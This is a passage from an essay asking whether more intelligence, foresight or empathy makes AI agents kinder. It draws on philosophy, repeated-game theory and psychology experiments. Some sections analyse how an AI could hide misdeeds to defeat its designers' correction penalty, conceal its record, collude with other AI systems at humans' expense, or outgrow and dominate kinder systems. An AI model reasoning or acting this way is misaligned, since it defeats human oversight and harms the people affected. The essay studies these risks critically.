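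Petersen sees that Hume's view makes this puzzling. If the AI revises its final goal to meet some standard, then meeting the standard was its final goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen's solution is coherence: the AI adjusts its beliefs and its possible goals until they fit together. He thinks this standard has enough content to guide the AI, but is too formal to be a goal in its own right. Scrooge may have learned in some such way that he valued warm cheer over cold cash. From there the argument continues:

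1. A superintelligence with a complex goal must work out what the goal is by seeking coherence.
2. To be coherent, it must fit its plans together with those of its future selves.
3. Software can copy itself and swap memories, so the AI will see no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that carries on the same project.
4. Looking back, it will see no sharp line between itself and the people who began the project either, or between their goals and everybody else's.
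5. So it will look for a goal that makes sense of everyone's goals together, and to do that is to reason ethically.

To argue that agents need coherence over time, Petersen uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom thinks such a man may be irrational but could still be a brilliant planner. Sharon Street describes what that planning would involve for a character called Hortense. To save a little money, Hortense books a painful operation for next Tuesday with no anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on Tuesday and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there, and her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plot. Petersen concludes that nobody can plan well while in conflict with their future self.

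The move from descendants back to ancestors is much harder to accept. People know that natural selection shaped them to leave as many descendants as possible, and they use contraception without feeling incoherent. Petersen could reply that people already have goals of their own, whereas his AI is still finding out what its goal is, and what its makers wanted is the best available evidence. That is a good reply, but only if the designers built the AI to treat its instructions as evidence of what somebody wanted. An AI that pursued the words as it first understood them would not have this reason to ask what its makers wanted.

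Coherence alone doesn't rule out cruelty. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who aims to maximise suffering. Petersen hopes that beliefs about the blurred boundaries between selves will rule out such cases, but a Caligula who came to believe that he and his victims were not really distinct might just want to make himself suffer too.

Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He admits that his argument would not apply to an AI with a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making objects of one alloy in one shape. He summarizes the argument in six claims, five that he finds in Bostrom and one of his own. If the claims were independent and equally likely, each would need a fairly high probability, about 82%, for all six to have a 30% chance of being true.

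Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, thinks an agent may have to revise even simple goals as it learns more. Engineers define a metre in terms of light, a vacuum and the second, which all depend on scientific theories that might turn out to be confused. If an AI's makers had written its goal in terms of phlogiston, the substance early chemists thought burning things gave off, the AI would have to reinterpret or abandon the goal on learning that no such substance exists.

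His target is what he calls the finality argument: an AI that wants titanium cubes will never choose another final goal, because fewer cubes would result. Bostrom himself allows exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, for example, so that others could trust it in deals, or delete a rarely relevant part of its goals to save memory. Totschnig goes further:

1. A general AI would understand the world, including the nature of goals.
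2. It would therefore know that a goal has force only if some further value supports it.
3. So it would pursue a goal only if it found the goal valid in the light of values it recognised.

Someone can know that a desire has no justification and still have it. People who learn that evolution gave them a taste for salt go on liking salty food. Similarly, an AI might know exactly what humans mean by a valid goal and see no reason to act on that knowledge. Totschnig points out that people sometimes change the direction of their lives because they have come to a different view of what is valuable. But those people already cared about living worthwhile lives, and an AI might not. Segerdahl (2022), replying to Totschnig, suspects that the whole discussion consists of projecting human self-images onto future AI. He reads critics of the paperclip scenario as objecting that it projects an image of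 today's machines when it should project one of general human intelligence.

Even if Totschnig is right that an AI could change its goals, he hasn't shown that the new goals would be kinder than the old ones. He acknowledges that the same argument that removes the fear of an AI bent on making paperclips also means we can't count on an AI to remain a loyal servant. An AI built to help people might decide on reflection that it couldn't justify that goal.

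### Feeling what others feel

David Pearce's argument about full-spectrum superintelligence can be put as a claim about knowledge:

1. Agony makes whoever feels it want it to stop.
2. People put their own pain first because they feel it and can only infer the pain of others, which is a limit on what they know.
3. An agent with full knowledge of other minds would know their pain from the inside.
4. So it would want their pain to stop, just as it wants its own to stop.

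Pearce's argument has an advantage over Nagel's because the motive comes with the pain, so Pearce doesn't have to explain why a judgement made from outside one's own point of view should motivate anyone. This would work like the calcium signal between connected cells.

Knowing a pain from the inside may mean remembering or imagining it, or it may mean being in pain. A surgeon who once broke her leg knows what a broken leg is like, but she doesn't suffer with every patient. An interrogator who was himself tortured may know better than anybody what he is inflicting, and may use that knowledge to cause more pain. So if remembering or imagining a pain is enough to know it fully, a person can have that knowledge without wanting to help.

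If full knowledge of another's pain requires the agent to be in pain itself, the agent has a motive to end its own pain. It could do that by helping the sufferer or by cutting the connection between them, and cutting the connection might be much easier. Pearce can point out that the agent would then no longer have full knowledge, but the agent needs a reason to prefer full knowledge to comfort, and its pain is a reason to prefer comfort.

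An agent that felt everyone's experiences from the inside would feel the bully's enjoyment as well as the victim's misery. It would still need concern weights to decide how much each should count. Pearce would probably say that the misery is worse. It often is, but if a large enough crowd enjoyed the bullying, their combined enjoyment might outweigh the victim's misery.

### Why the ideal observer has to be impartial

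Philosophers who wanted to define morality in terms of a perfectly informed judge ran into this problem. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly, but Firth also required it to be disinterested and dispassionate, meaning that it has no interests or emotions directed at particular people or things. It must also be consistent and otherwise a normal human being.

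Knowledge and imagination weren't enough because a mother who knew everything about every child, and could picture each of their lives perfectly, might still save her own child first. Firth also required the observer to be normal. A normal person who vividly imagines a stranger's agony usually feels some sympathy, but the spiteful factory owner might enjoy imagining it. So Firth's observer is benevolent partly because he made it impartial and partly because he gave it normal human feelings. Petersen says his AI's reasoning would resemble an ideal observer's. If so, it also has to be impartial, and he bases that impartiality on the claim about blurred selves.

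According to full-information accounts, what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you were fully informed, including about what it would be like to live each of the lives open to you. Connie Rosati raised doubts about this in 1995. What a life is like depends partly on who is living it, so a timid person who samples a daredevil's life while staying timid gets the wrong impression. To appreciate that life she would have to become bolder, and then she might no longer appreciate the quiet life as she once did. There may be no single point of view from which anyone could appreciate all the lives open to them. Even if someone reached one, they might have changed so much that it is unclear why their preferences should settle what is good for the original person.

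Rosati was writing about what is good for a person, but her doubts also apply to predictions about what an AI would want if it knew everything. Its goals may depend on the character it starts with and on how learning changes that character. If so, there is no single set of goals that an AI would have with full information, and no guarantee that its goals would be kind.

### An AI that avoids learning its purpose

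Paulo Garcia, an engineer, proposes a design in which more intelligence is supposed to bring better behaviour whatever goal the AI starts with. Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, describes an "oblivious agent" with a hidden utility function, u′, which gives every possible state of the world a score. The agent can look up the score of a state it is considering, but it can't inspect the function, and it loses points for learning anything about it:

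u = u′ − k

Here k is the penalty, which rises with how much the agent knows about u′. The agent forgets the score of each state it chooses, so it doesn't learn the function just by acting. It can't delete any other information. Garcia assumes the designers will step in whenever they dislike what the agent does. The agent will learn something about u′ from their correction, so it will lose points. To avoid this, it has to work out what the designers want and do that.

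Suppose the hidden function gives 100 points to a state that the designers would hate and 20 to one that they would like. If they are certain to correct the agent in the bad state, and it loses k points when corrected, it prefers the good state as long as k is more than 80. The same reasoning applies whatever the hidden function rewards. A more intelligent agent will have a better idea of what the designers want, so Garcia concludes that alignment becomes more likely as intelligence grows.

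But a more intelligent agent may also be better at hiding what it has done. Let P be its chance of getting away with it, and suppose it keeps the 100 points either way. The bad state is then worth 100 − (1 − P)k. The designers need a penalty above 8,000 to deter the agent if P is 99%, and above 80,000 if P is 99.9%. Garcia says that some penalty will always be large enough unless the agent is completely certain of success. But the designers have to set the penalty in advance, and any penalty they choose will be too small for an agent that is skilled enough at deception. He also admits that the agent's best strategy might be to change what the designers want.

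Whether the agent acts prosocially depends mostly on its design and on the people who correct it. The agent is like an indifferent factory owner who faces a fine. Its intelligence helps it predict what will be penalized but doesn't make it care about anyone. If cruel designers corrected it whenever it was kind, a more intelligent agent would be more reliably cruel. Garcia didn't run an experiment because he thought no agent at the time understood other minds well enough for one.

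### The patient in the next bed

Imagine an AI in charge of a burn ward. It knows everything about one patient's pain, from the firing of each nerve to what he would give to make it stop. The AI has a painkiller it doesn't need for anything else, but it doesn't give him the drug.

People who think such an AI is possible have to accept that no further information about the patient would help, because the AI already has it all. If they also agree with Hume, they must accept that the AI isn't making a mistake, though they can still hate what it does and try to stop it.

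In his 1979 lectures, printed in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Nagel imagines a man with severe burns who understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller. The man then asks how the pain of the groaning patient beside him could give him any reason to want that patient to have one. Nagel calls the question crazy, because the other man's pain is just as awful and that is the reason. He no longer accuses people who think this way of solipsism. He grants that someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched may not be contradicting himself or expecting anything false, but he still calls the preference unreasonable and objectively wrong. An AI on the ward could agree that humans call it unreasonable and still plan just as well.

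Pearce has to deny that the case is possible as described. In his view, an AI that really knew the patient's pain would want to stop it, so this one must be missing something. An internalist about moral judgement can similarly say that the AI doesn't really grasp that it is acting wrongly. If so, some of its predictions should be wrong, perhaps about what the patient will do when the pain gets worse, or whether a nurse will risk her job to get him the drug. If the AI gets all of these right, it can run the ward without whatever it is missing, and the patient still doesn't get the painkiller.

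## When does looking further ahead make self-interested agents cooperate?

Looking further ahead can make self-interested agents cooperate when the people they deal with can reward or punish them later. The patient in the burn ward can't repay the AI for a painkiller or make it regret withholding one, but most people who deal with each other have some way to do so. A shopkeeper who cares nothing for her customers still gives correct change because she wants them to come back next week. This is the most modest version of the claim that a wider model makes agents more prosocial, since nobody's concern weights have to change.

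### What one defection costs

In the donation game, cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects once and then never cooperating again. A player who always cooperates earns b − c in every round, and with discounting the whole series is worth (b − c)/(1 − γ). A player who defects at the start receives b without paying c, and gets nothing after that. So cooperation pays if

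(b − c)/(1 − γ) > b

which simplifies to γ > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for γ is 1/3. At γ = 0.5, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting is worth 3, so the player cooperates. At γ = 0.25, cooperating is worth about 2.7 and defecting is still worth 3, so the player defects.

In a repeated game, the discount factor γ must reflect both patience and the chance of meeting again. Someone who discounts by only 1% per round but has a 30% chance of meeting the same partner again has an effective γ of about 0.3 and does better by defecting. Even patient people therefore have no selfish reason to be nice to a stranger they don't expect to meet again.

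Looking further ahead can also undo cooperation. If two selfish players know that the tenth round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Nothing they do in the ninth round can then affect the tenth, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who look only two rounds ahead wouldn't notice the problem until near the end.

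### Learning by trial and error

The derivation assumes that the player already knows how the partner will respond. Geng and colleagues worked out when agents would learn to cooperate from experience alone. In their main model, each agent keeps a running estimate of its own discounted reward from each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes chooses at random. An arrangement is stable if learning pulls the agents back to it after their estimates drift slightly.

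These are the conditions when exploration is very rare, with thresholds for b = 3 and c = 1:

| Arrangement | What follows a defection | Stable if | Threshold for γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | The pair never cooperate again | γ > c/b | 1/3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Both defect for one round, then both cooperate | γ > c/(b − c) | 1/2 |
| Reputation, which others see with probability q = 0.5 | Later partners who see the bad reputation refuse to help | γq > c/b | 2/3 |
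| Degradable environment, where b falls from 3 to 1 | Cooperation yields less in the next round | γ > c/(b_A − b_B) | 1/2 |

A player using win-stay, lose-shift cooperates after any round in which both players did the same thing and defects after any other. A lone defector saves 1 now but loses 2 in the next round, when both players defect instead of cooperating. This punishment is milder than grim trigger's, so players must be more patient for it to deter them, but it lets the pair return to cooperation after a mistake.

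With reputations, players can punish a defector who never harmed them. But each new partner sees the defector's record only with probability q, and otherwise assumes it is good. If q were 0.3, γ would have to exceed 1.1, which is impossible because even a perfectly patient player has a γ of 1. Geng and colleagues derived this condition for a simple rule under which anyone who refuses to help gets a bad reputation, even for refusing to help a defector. They also tested eight rules that can excuse such a refusal. With perfect observation, all eight support cooperation when γ exceeds c/b.

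In the degradable environment, agents see only whether the environment is productive or degraded, and they don't need to recognise or remember one another. Any defection degrades it for the next round, and joint cooperation keeps it productive or restores it. A defector saves c now but receives the lower benefit b_B instead of b_A next round. A factory owner who drinks from the river has this kind of reason to keep it clean. However, if the benefit fell only from 3 to 2.5, the threshold would be 2, and no selfish agent, however patient, would cooperate in every state of the environment.

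The same problem gets worse in groups. Geng and colleagues also studied a public goods game in which the multiplier on contributions is r_A in a prosperous environment and r_B in a degraded one. Each defector makes degradation more likely, and recovery requires everybody to cooperate. Lasting cooperation in a group of k agents requires

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

With their values of 2.8 and 1.2, the right-hand side stays below 4.4 even for an almost perfectly patient agent. Only groups of up to four can keep cooperating, because in larger groups each member's own defection has too small an effect on the risk. Real fisheries have many more users, and may also have quotas and inspectors, which the model leaves out.

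Patience also affects the outcome less than the thresholds might suggest. When exploration is rare, always defecting is stable at every γ, because an agent gains nothing by cooperating with a partner who will never reciprocate. In the simulations, very patient agents (γ = 0.999) that began by defecting did eventually learn win-stay, lose-shift. This happened because they learned from small samples of experience, in which chance variation sometimes made cooperation look better than it was.

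Too much patience can make grim trigger unstable if the agents explore a little. With b = 3, c = 1 and random choices 10% of the time, it is stable only for γ between about 0.39 and 0.97. Above that range, an agent stuck in mutual defection does better by cooperating repeatedly, losing c each time, in the hope that its partner will cooperate by accident in the same round and restore mutual cooperation. It therefore stops carrying out the threat that kept its partner cooperating. Win-stay, lose-shift has no such upper limit, though the same amount of exploration raises the minimum γ it needs from 0.5 to about 0.65.

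Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, isn't stable either. Against a tit-for-tat player, an agent that is patient enough does best by cooperating no matter what happened in the last round. So it has no reason to keep copying, and if it drifts into always cooperating, others can exploit it.

### The folk theorem

Game theorists had long known that repeating a game makes many outcomes possible, which is why they call the result the folk theorem. It says, roughly, that if players are patient enough, any average payoffs the game allows can arise in an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could force them down to. In an equilibrium, no player would gain by being the only one to change strategy. In the donation game, a player can always get at least 0 by defecting forever, so any possible average payoffs that are above 0 for both players can arise in an equilibrium.

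Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2 per round when b = 3 and c = 1, is one example. But suppose that Bob cooperates in every round and Alice in every second round, and that both will defect forever if either departs from this pattern. Alice then averages 2.5 per round and Bob only 0.5. Bob has no better option, because if he departs from the pattern he will soon get nothing.

This arrangement holds if γ is above about 0.77. A less patient Bob would wait for a round in which Alice cooperates, defect to get the payoff of 3, and let the arrangement collapse. Looking further ahead makes Bob easier to exploit, because he has more to lose from ending a bad relationship.

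The folk theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. They may share the gains equally, Alice may take most of them, or both may defect forever. Even patient players will defect if each expects the other to, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

### What people do in repeated games

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette, 2018) surveys laboratory experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and pools data from many of them. No experiment can go on forever, so after each round a random draw decides whether the pair plays another. The probability of continuing serves as γ.

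People cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue and when cooperation could be an equilibrium. But most people still defected in many of the games where cooperation could be an equilibrium. Cooperation reached high levels only when it was worth the risk even for players unsure what their partner would do.

One way to measure this is to assume that the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to always defect. Playing grim trigger then earns more than always defecting if γ > 2c/(b + c), which is 1/2 for b = 3 and c = 1. At γ = 0.4, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but grim trigger earns about 1.2 on average against such a partner, while always defecting earns 1.5. At γ = 0.75, grim trigger earns 3.5 and always defecting still earns 1.5. Someone may therefore reasonably want γ to be well above the minimum for a cooperative equilibrium before trusting a stranger.

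The experimenters varied how much future play there was and told the players. The results are good evidence that people respond to the incentive, but weaker evidence about foresight, because they don't show what would happen if the same people thought further ahead in the same game.

### Planning two rounds ahead

In simulations, researchers can change agents' foresight alone. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) varied how many rounds agents planned for in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were the same as in Shimo's games, with 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 5 for a lone defector. The agents in the planning test were not entirely selfish, since they put 30% of their weight on the partner's payoff and 70% on their own, a concern weight of about 0.43.

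Against a tit-for-tat partner, an agent that considered only the current round cooperated in 47.0% of rounds, while an agent that planned two rounds cooperated in 94.7%. The first agent's average payoff was about 2.4, and the second's was about 2.9.

With these payoffs, even a selfish agent that plans two rounds ahead should cooperate with tit-for-tat. When the partner is about to cooperate, defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6, whereas cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8. So the agent cooperates now and plans to defect in the next round. In the next round, it repeats the calculation and puts off defecting again.

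Planning further made little difference against the fixed strategies in the test other than tit-for-tat. Planning further can change an agent's first move only if the agent expects different first moves to lead to different responses. By the end of the game, the agent rated tit-for-tat about 99 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a cooperative move than after a defection. For the other partners, that gap was at most about 8 points.

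When the agents played partners like themselves, planning three rounds ahead instead of one reduced mutual cooperation from 19.5% to 14.1% of rounds. These partners hardly responded to what the agent had just done, so a cooperative move gained it very little. Albarracin and colleagues conclude that deeper planning magnifies the effect of whatever is in the agent's model of its partner. An agent that expects its partner to return cooperation will cooperate more when it plans further ahead. Deeper planning also magnifies the effect of errors in the model, so an agent that underestimates its partner's willingness to retaliate may ruin a profitable relationship.

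In another comparison, all the agents considered only the current round. Agents that learned about their partners but gave no weight to the partners' payoffs never settled into mutual cooperation. Agents that could learn equally well but put 60% of their weight on the partner's payoff cooperated with each other in 95% of rounds. When one of these agents faced a partner that always defected, it predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating and earned nothing.

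### When the weaker side has little to offer

The results so far depend on the partner's ability to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose an AI gives up 1 unit per round to help a person (c = 1), and the person can give back only b. The AI's threshold is still c/b, so as b falls from 3 to 2, 1.5 and 1.1, the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.50, 0.67 and 0.91. Once b is 1 or less, a selfish AI stops helping no matter how far ahead it looks.

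The person doesn't have to get weaker for this to happen. A translator may be very useful to an AI that translates badly and worthless to the next version. Being able to harm the AI would help her as much as being useful to it, since the AI would count avoiding her attack as part of b. But a more capable AI may also be better at defending itself.

An AI that looks further ahead may also be better at hiding what it does. Under the reputation condition, γq > c/b, with b = 3 and c = 1, an AI whose partners see its record 90% of the time needs a γ above about 0.37. If it learns to conceal two-thirds of what they would have seen, q falls to 0.3 and γ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible.

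The derivation also assumes that both sides get nothing after a betrayal. If the stronger side could seize resources worth 2.5 per round, more than the 2 it earns from mutual cooperation, greater patience would make seizure more attractive.

Concern for the person would remove most of these problems. If the AI's help is worth 3 to her, an AI with a concern weight above 1/3 will help even when b is zero, nobody is watching and they will never meet again.

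### Cooperation at other people's expense

People outside the game may have even less protection than its weaker player. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each earns 5 a day if both charge a high price, and 2 if both charge a low price. If only one cuts its price, it takes all the customers and earns 8, while the other earns nothing.

An owner who thinks only about today cuts the price. An owner who expects a rival to answer with low prices forever will keep the price high if

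5/(1 − γ) > 8 + 2γ/(1 − γ)

which holds when γ is above 1/2. Two far-sighted owners can then keep prices high without ever speaking to each other. Together they earn 6 a day more than they would at the low price, and the money comes from the drivers.

Software can also learn to do this. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated competition between pricing programs that used the same kind of learning as Geng and colleagues' agents. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, though nobody had told them to collude and they couldn't communicate. If one cut its price, its rivals cut theirs too, and then prices gradually rose again.

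In this game, the station owners treat each other well, and each is better off because the other looks ahead. They may know exactly what the high price does to a poor family that needs to drive to work, but drivers with no other station to go to can't punish them for charging it. AI systems that could rely on each other to keep bargains might leave humans in the same position as the drivers.

### Do cooperative agents win in the end?

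Some people hope that even very powerful agents will have a selfish reason to be kind if they look far enough ahead. *Make Superintelligence Loving*, an online essay, assumes that superintelligences will become self-interested and that evolution will favour those with the best traits for survival. A ruthless system that identifies with its own hardware and software might win for a decade or so. But over thousands of years, its hardware, software and tasks may all change, and only its striving to survive will remain. The essay suggests that a system that sees itself as this striving might recognise itself in every other living thing.

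A superintelligence might also gain by keeping other life around as insurance against a catastrophe that destroys all digital life. Smaller animals carried life on in this way after an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. The essay therefore recommends encouraging early systems to think about their survival over very long periods, in the hope that they will skip the ruthless stage.

This doesn't give a superintelligence much reason to protect humans in particular. It could keep bacteria and insects as a backup in case digital life were lost, and it could guard against most other disasters by putting copies of itself on several planets. One reader objected that a superintelligence that loved all individuals equally might replace humans with insects. Another pointed out that a superintelligence would already have thought about the long term more deeply than any human. If so, human encouragement could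 matter only at an earlier stage, which is when the essay's author hopes to intervene.

A harder problem is that an agent has to survive long enough to benefit from its long-term strategy. Suppose a ruthless system grows by 10% a year, and a kind one grows by 5% because it uses some of its resources to look after people. If they start at the same size, the ruthless system will be about ten times as large after 50 years. By then it may be able to decide whether the kind one survives.

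A group of powerful systems could prevent this by agreeing to punish any member that mistreats humans. As with other agreements of this kind, members would have to detect violations and follow through on punishing them. Members would also be tempted to meet the terms with as little effort as possible, for example by keeping the required number of humans alive in miserable conditions. And somebody would first have to get the group to care about humans, since its members could just as easily enforce an agreement that ignored humans.

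*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* claims more broadly that complex systems naturally settle into cooperation and that defection is a pathological exception, like cancer. It argues that a superintelligence that understood the full consequences of defecting, including damage to the systems it depends on, would have strong selfish reasons to cooperate. That argument is sound as long as the superintelligence depends on those systems. But in Geng and colleagues' models, learners can also settle into mutual defection, at every level of patience. The essay says its author would reconsider if experiments showed that defection increases with intelligence. Albarracin and colleagues' finding that deeper planners cooperated slightly less is some evidence of this, though planning depth is only one part of intelligence and deeper planners cooperated more against tit-for-tat.

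### Partners who will never meet

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, tries to explain cooperation without rewards or punishments. He begins with a version of the donation game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply, without conferring, with C or D. Replying C gives each of the other 19 people $2, while replying D gives the person who replies $5. Each person receives $38 if everybody chooses C and $5 if everybody chooses D. Yet whatever the others do, a person gets $5 more by choosing D.

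Now suppose the letter adds that the organiser picked these 20 people because they think alike. Your choosing C is then evidence that the others are choosing it too. If p is the chance that each of the others chooses C given that you do, and p′ the chance given that you choose D, your expected winnings are 38p from C and 5 + 38p′ from D. Choosing C is better if p exceeds p′ by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason superrationality.

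Oesterheld combines this with the idea that the universe is probably vast, and that some distant beings reason much as we do. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live where little of it remains. She can reduce it by one more unit, or do 100 units of good for agents elsewhere who value other things, such as art. Helping them is evidence that similar reasoners with other values are reducing suffering in places she can't reach. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* extends the idea to machines. According to the explainer, which uses the later name "evidential cooperation in large worlds", no physical interaction is involved.

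This would help with the power gap, because it doesn't require the beneficiary to give anything back. A powerful agent might help a weaker one because doing so is evidence that even more powerful agents, facing the same kind of choice, will help it. It wouldn't matter whether they ever met or how heavily the powerful agent discounted the future.

Many philosophers reject the first step. Your reply can't cause the other 19 people to change theirs, so on a causal view of rational choice you should take the $5. David Lewis defended defection on these grounds in 1979. Oesterheld finds this argument much less convincing when the other 19 are exact copies of you in the same situation. But humans and AI systems aren't exact copies of each other, and it is hard to say how much a superintelligence could learn from its own choice about anyone else's.

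Even if the reasoning is right, it may apply less to agents who know more. Oesterheld expects it to have few implications on Earth, partly because people usually have better evidence about what others will do than their own decision. Someone who has already read the other 19 replies learns nothing about them by choosing C, and loses $5. A wider model of other agents could therefore remove a reason to cooperate. Oesterheld favours "updateless" decision procedures, which follow the policy the agent would have wanted to adopt before learning such facts. An agent using one might still choose C, but not every intelligent agent will necessarily use one.

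The agent must also care about what happens in distant parts of the universe and have some idea of what the agents there want. A paperclip maximiser might meet the first condition if it wanted paperclips everywhere. But Oesterheld argues that an agent gets the benefit only by helping other superrational cooperators. If the burn patient has never reasoned superrationally, the AI has a superrational reason to give him the painkiller only if some distant cooperator cares about burn patients.

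## Does understanding other people make humans kinder?

Understanding other people can make humans kinder, but in some experiments it made them greedier or more dishonest. The effect depends largely on whether they already see the other person as someone to help or someone to beat. Humans are also good subjects for studying concern that goes beyond self-interest, because they sometimes help strangers who can never repay them.

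### Helping someone who has already defected

The American psychologist Daniel Batson has spent decades testing his empathy-altruism hypothesis. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he describes empathic concern as emotion felt for someone in need, such as sympathy or tenderness. He claims it produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. To induce empathic concern, experimenters usually have participants read or hear about someone's trouble while imagining how that person feels. Other participants get the same story but are told to stay objective.

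Batson and Ahmad (2001), in *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma II*, had 60 undergraduate women play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each woman knew before choosing that the other player had already defected, so she would earn more by defecting too. The empathy induction raised the share who cooperated from 5% to 45%. The 5% rate is close to normal. In the one-round games of *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, fewer than 3% of choices were to cooperate while expecting the partner to defect, even among people who had been generous in a different game.

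In the donation game, a player needs the same concern weight to cooperate whether or not the other player defects. Empathy seems to have raised many of these women's concern above such a threshold, at least for one decision about one person.

They might still have been trying to end their own discomfort, which was also a problem for Pearce's argument. Batson and his colleagues had tested this in 1981 with 44 women, who watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks and could offer to take her place. Some could leave early if they refused, and others had to keep watching. The experimenters also led some to believe that Elaine shared their values and interests, and others that she didn't. These are the percentages who offered to take the shocks:

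| What they believed about Elaine | Had to keep watching | Could leave |
|---|---|---|
| She was unlike them | 64% | 18% |
| She was like them | 82% | 91% |

Most of the women who thought Elaine was like them helped her whether or not they could leave. Among the women who could leave, 91% of those who thought she was like them helped, compared with 18% of those who thought she was unlike them. With only 11 women in each group, the exact percentages mean little, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Learning about Elaine's interests gave the women no new information about how much the shocks hurt, but it seems to have changed how much her pain mattered to them.

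Later results are mixed, and suggest that inducing empathy can change what people do, but not reliably. *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions* (Klimecki, Mayer and colleagues, 2016) used the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has to accept the division. Players shared more after an empathy induction, and the rise in their empathy predicted over 40% of the rise in sharing. But the same people played with and without the induction, so they may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* reports no effect from a widely used perspective-taking exercise in a dictator game with real money. *Empathy and cooperation vary with gender in Chinese junior high school adolescents* cites a meta-analysis of 11 studies in which the link between empathy and cooperation was unstable.

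### Looking into a rival's mind

Considering other people's point of view can also backfire. In *When perspective taking increases taking*, Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) studied groups that had to share a limited resource. People who thought about the other members' views said it would be fair to take less for themselves, but then took more. The Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking* describes one experiment in which the resource was high-quality chocolate chips for a cookie-baking contest.

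Another experiment, described by Epley in *Be Mindwise*, simulated a dispute over cod fishing in the North Atlantic. People negotiated in fours, each representing a fishing group. They all saw how many fish the stock needed to survive, how much each fishing group could catch and what else each could do if the fishery collapsed. After 25 minutes of talks, each person decided how much to catch the next year. In some of the negotiations, people first considered what each of the others would think was fair. They trusted one another less and planned larger catches, which would have destroyed the stock fastest.

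Epley and his colleagues call this reactive egoism, in which people act selfishly first because they expect others to be selfish. The effect was weaker in cooperative settings. Epley says that fishermen in such conflicts tend to overestimate each other's selfishness. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that accurate understanding makes people less kind, since the people who took more fish may have misjudged the others.

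Imagining another person's point of view adds no information about them. It makes people rely more on what they already believe, including their stereotypes. In one test, Epley and his colleagues asked members of 104 couples to predict their partner's answers to 20 questions about attitudes. The predictions were off by an average of 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. People who first wrote about a day in their partner's life and tried to take the partner's point of view did slightly worse, averaging 1.7. Those who asked their partner the questions beforehand cut the error nearly in half. *Perspective mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments, and Epley says he has yet to find evidence that imagining someone's perspective systematically improves accuracy.

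So the cod experiment needs another version, in which each group learns what the others really intend. This should reduce overfishing if the others intend to hold back, but might make it worse if they really are greedy. A related result suggests that an accurate view of others can make things worse. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) ran four experiments on people who had worked together, and found that those who had contributed most became less satisfied and less keen to collaborate again after they considered what the others had done. This may be partly because some of them correctly noticed that they had done most of the work.

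Jason Pierce and his colleagues found in *From Glue to Gasoline* (2013) that thinking about a competitor can also lead to cheating. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy*, 70 MBA students recalled someone they had either competed or cooperated with, and imagined negotiating with that person. Imagining the other side's tactics made students who recalled a competitor more willing to use unethical tactics themselves, but had no such effect on those who recalled a partner.

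In another experiment, 233 MBA students did similar exercises and then had four minutes to solve four anagrams. Two had no solution, so anyone who reported solving more than two was lying. Students who had taken a competitor's perspective exaggerated more than students who had taken a partner's. The competitor had nothing to do with the anagrams, so these students weren't exaggerating to protect themselves from the competitor.

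The instructions may explain part of this. A student asked to imagine a rival's tactics will naturally think of tricks, and might have thought of something else if asked what the rival feared losing. Still, people in real conflicts mostly want to know what the other side is planning, so the experiment probably reflects how they use perspective-taking.

Perspective-taking can also improve prediction without making anyone nicer or nastier. Karbowski and Ramsza (2017), in *Imagine-Self Perspective-Taking and Rational Self-Interested Behavior*, gave 404 students a game with imaginary money. One player chose between a risky option, which paid 600 euros or lost 300, and a safe one, which paid 500 or 300. Each option paid the higher amount if the other player made the obvious choice, which always earned that player 600 instead of 500. The risky option is therefore better on average if the other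 player's chance of making the obvious choice is above 6/7 (about 86%).

Without extra instructions, 90% of the students in the other role made the obvious choice, but only 37% of the students who faced the risk took it. That share rose to 59% when the researchers first asked them what they would do in the other player's position. They had become better at predicting the other player and used this to earn more. Under this game's payoffs, the other player couldn't lose as a result, but in a game where one player could gain by exploiting the other, the same improvement might have done harm.

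### Knowing a feeling and sharing it

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what someone thinks or feels, from affective empathy, which is being moved by it. Cognitive empathy is part of the world model and helps the factory owner estimate how much the people downstream will lose. Affective empathy influences how much their loss counts in his decision.

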